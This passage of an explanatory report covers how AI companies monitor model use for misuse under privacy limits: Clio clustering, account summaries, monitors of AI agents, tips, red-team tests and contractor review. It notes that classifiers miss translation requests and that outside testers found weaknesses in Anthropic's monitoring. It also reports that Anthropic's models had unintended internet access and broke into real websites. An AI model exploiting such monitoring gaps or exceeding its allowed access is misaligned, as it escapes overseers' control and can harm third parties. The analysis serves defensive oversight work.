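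Decisions based on such signals alone could punish many innocent users. In the 100-million example, reviewers dismissed about 1,900 of the cascade's 2,000 daily false alarms. If the company acted on every signal without reading anything, all 2,000 would lead to sanctions. OpenAI has not published the system's error rates or said how often it would act without more information, and it may treat low-severity signals only as a reason to contact the customer.

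The customer can fill some of the gap, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. But in a company of three people, the person who receives the alert may be the one who caused it. A customer that is deliberately misusing the model also has a strong reason not to share the content.

OpenAI would also learn less from its mistakes. Suppose the system raises 100 alerts, of which 30 are real misuse and 70 are false alarms. Customers share the conversations behind 40 of the false alarms, but only 5 of the real cases. OpenAI then has 45 cases with known answers, and only 11% of them are real misuse, compared with 30% of all alerts. If it trained a detector on these 45 cases without correcting for how it got them, the detector would probably flag too little misuse.

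Ordinary zero data retention also prevents a company from searching old conversations. Anthropic could check what its contractors had done only because it still had the transcripts. After a similar failure in a service with ordinary zero data retention, the company could not find out what it had missed. Private Safety Processing might allow a new automated search if the customer still had the content, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify how long customers must keep it.

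Anthropic initially chose to keep the data. In April 2026, it said it had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. It later introduced its 30-day retention rule for businesses that want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

One of Anthropic's reasons for retaining data is that it can protect customers. An attacker who steals a customer's account or API key may use it against that customer's own systems, data or employees. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is a stronger argument than a general appeal to safety, because the customer who gives up some privacy also benefits. It will not persuade every customer, since some have legal duties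 that rule out retention.

Some failures also last much longer than 30 days. If Anthropic had deleted its contractors' transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only about the last month of an eleven-month gap. Keeping records longer would leave more to search, but also more for a thief or a court to obtain.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Clio, a system that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, can find problems that nobody has defined in advance. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that capture their meaning and groups similar ones. A model titles and describes each group, and the system arranges the groups into broader topics. Analysts can browse these topics without reading any conversations. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few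 users or conversations.

To test Clio's grouping, the researchers created 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. The test measured how well Clio sorts ordinary topics, but people who misuse a model may disguise theirs.

The researchers also compared Clio's ratings of which groups of conversations were concerning with the results of Anthropic's existing misuse classifiers. The two broadly agreed, but the classifiers sometimes failed to flag harmful content when a user asked Claude to translate it, and Clio picked up these conversations. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job seekers who pasted in their CVs, programmers with security questions, and players working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

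Clio also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a clear violation, but the repetition across accounts revealed the network.

Comparing Clio's results with the classifiers' can reveal kinds of mistakes. Once analysts know, for example, that translation requests get past a classifier, they can write test cases and collect training examples. The comparison cannot measure recall, because Clio and the classifiers may miss the same conversations.

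A system like Clio might have detected the distressed ChatGPT users if OpenAI had used one. Hundreds of thousands of people with similar beliefs about a chatbot would easily have formed a group, without anyone having to define the problem first. An analyst would still have had to recognize why the group mattered, since a title such as "philosophical conversations about AI consciousness" does not sound alarming.

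Clio is much less suited to finding rare and dangerous misuse. If a group needs at least 100 accounts and only three people ask how to make a nerve agent, Clio either drops their group or puts them into a larger one, such as "chemistry questions", where they are hard to see. A lower minimum would make them more visible but also make individuals easier to identify. Anthropic eases this conflict by running Clio separately for safety investigations, and only a few authorised staff can see the results. Clio leaves out some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so it cannot make up for the loss of human review for them.

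In 2025 Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google presented Urania, a related system with stronger privacy protection. It uses *differential privacy*, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the published result. This makes it hard to learn anything about one person from the output, so systems like Urania are poorly suited to finding one dangerous user. They could still reveal a common problem that a company has overlooked.

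### Summaries of an account's activity

A company can use hierarchical summarisation to find individual users, as Anthropic does to detect influence operations. The method works only if the summaries keep the details that matter.

Anthropic monitors its own AI agents with a similar tool, which provides some evidence on this. One stage flags suspicious actions. Another filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest to find the most worrying ones. Researchers then review roughly 50 agent sessions a week. As thezvi points out, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 in Anthropic's tests, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

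A manager could easily mistake such a filter for an improvement. Suppose a company applied it to the classifier's flags in the 100-million example, and the filter discarded 60% of the real cases. Reviewers would get 380 real cases and about 540 false alarms a day. The filter's precision would be 41%, higher than the judge's 30% in the original cascade, but the judge passed on more than twice as many real cases.

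Summaries of a single account also miss misuse that people spread across several accounts. A company can summarise related accounts together, but it must first work out which ones are related, and a shared office network or payment card may link people who have nothing to do with each other.

### Tips, tests and user reports

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover unauthorized access that its detectors had missed. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web reports that the access had been open for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview had been available for about two of those weeks without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning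 about it.

Anthropic responded quickly, but it could act only after someone reported the misuse. A tip requires someone who knows about the misuse, objects to it and knows whom to contact. Tips are more likely when several people know about the misuse, as in this case, than when a lone user keeps a plan private. Anthropic also discovered that its classifiers had not been running on the contractor platforms, and corrected this in the same month. It is unclear whether the tip led to that discovery.

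Outside experts can also search for gaps deliberately. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, appears to be much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Such tests can reveal a gap before anyone has exploited it, but checking whether someone already has requires a search of past traffic.

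One company's disclosure can lead another to find its own failures. Events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review old tests, and only then did it discover that its models had had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and had broken into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic says it publishes its own failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web reported that, as of August 2026, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

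User reports are most useful when the user is the victim or knows the victim. A family member may notice that a relative's chatbot conversations have become dangerous long before a detector flags them. The emails to OpenAI's executives suggest that companies should also look for patterns in messages that are not complaints, for instance by grouping customer support emails by topic. Reading those emails raises fewer privacy concerns than reading chats, because users meant the company to read them.

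### Contractors who read chats for other reasons

OpenAI pays people to read conversations that no detector has flagged. In Project Lily, the programme Cox describes, hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real prompts and sometimes see whole conversations. Their task is to improve the answers, for example by making them less flattering. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits some gets through. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models.

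These contractors could come across misuse or distress that the detectors missed, but it is unclear whether they are supposed to report it, or whether OpenAI could trace a conversation back to an account if they did. Suppose 300 contractors each read 100 randomly chosen conversations a day. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse, as in the first example of a detector, they would see about 30 cases a day. If one in 100,000 did, they would see about one every three days.

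The real number could be higher or lower, because OpenAI may not choose the conversations at random. If it picks ones that users rated badly, for instance, contractors may rarely see misuse in which ChatGPT gave the user what they wanted. A contractor judging whether an answer is too flattering may also not recognise a disguised question about explosives.

OpenAI could add a button that sends a worrying conversation to its safety team, which would check it before anyone looked up the account. The contractors would still not know who wrote it. But users would face a new risk, because a contractor hired to judge ChatGPT's answers could set off an investigation of them. OpenAI would have to tell users about this clearly. Cox quotes a person who works with the prompts and doubts that users know anyone reads their chats.
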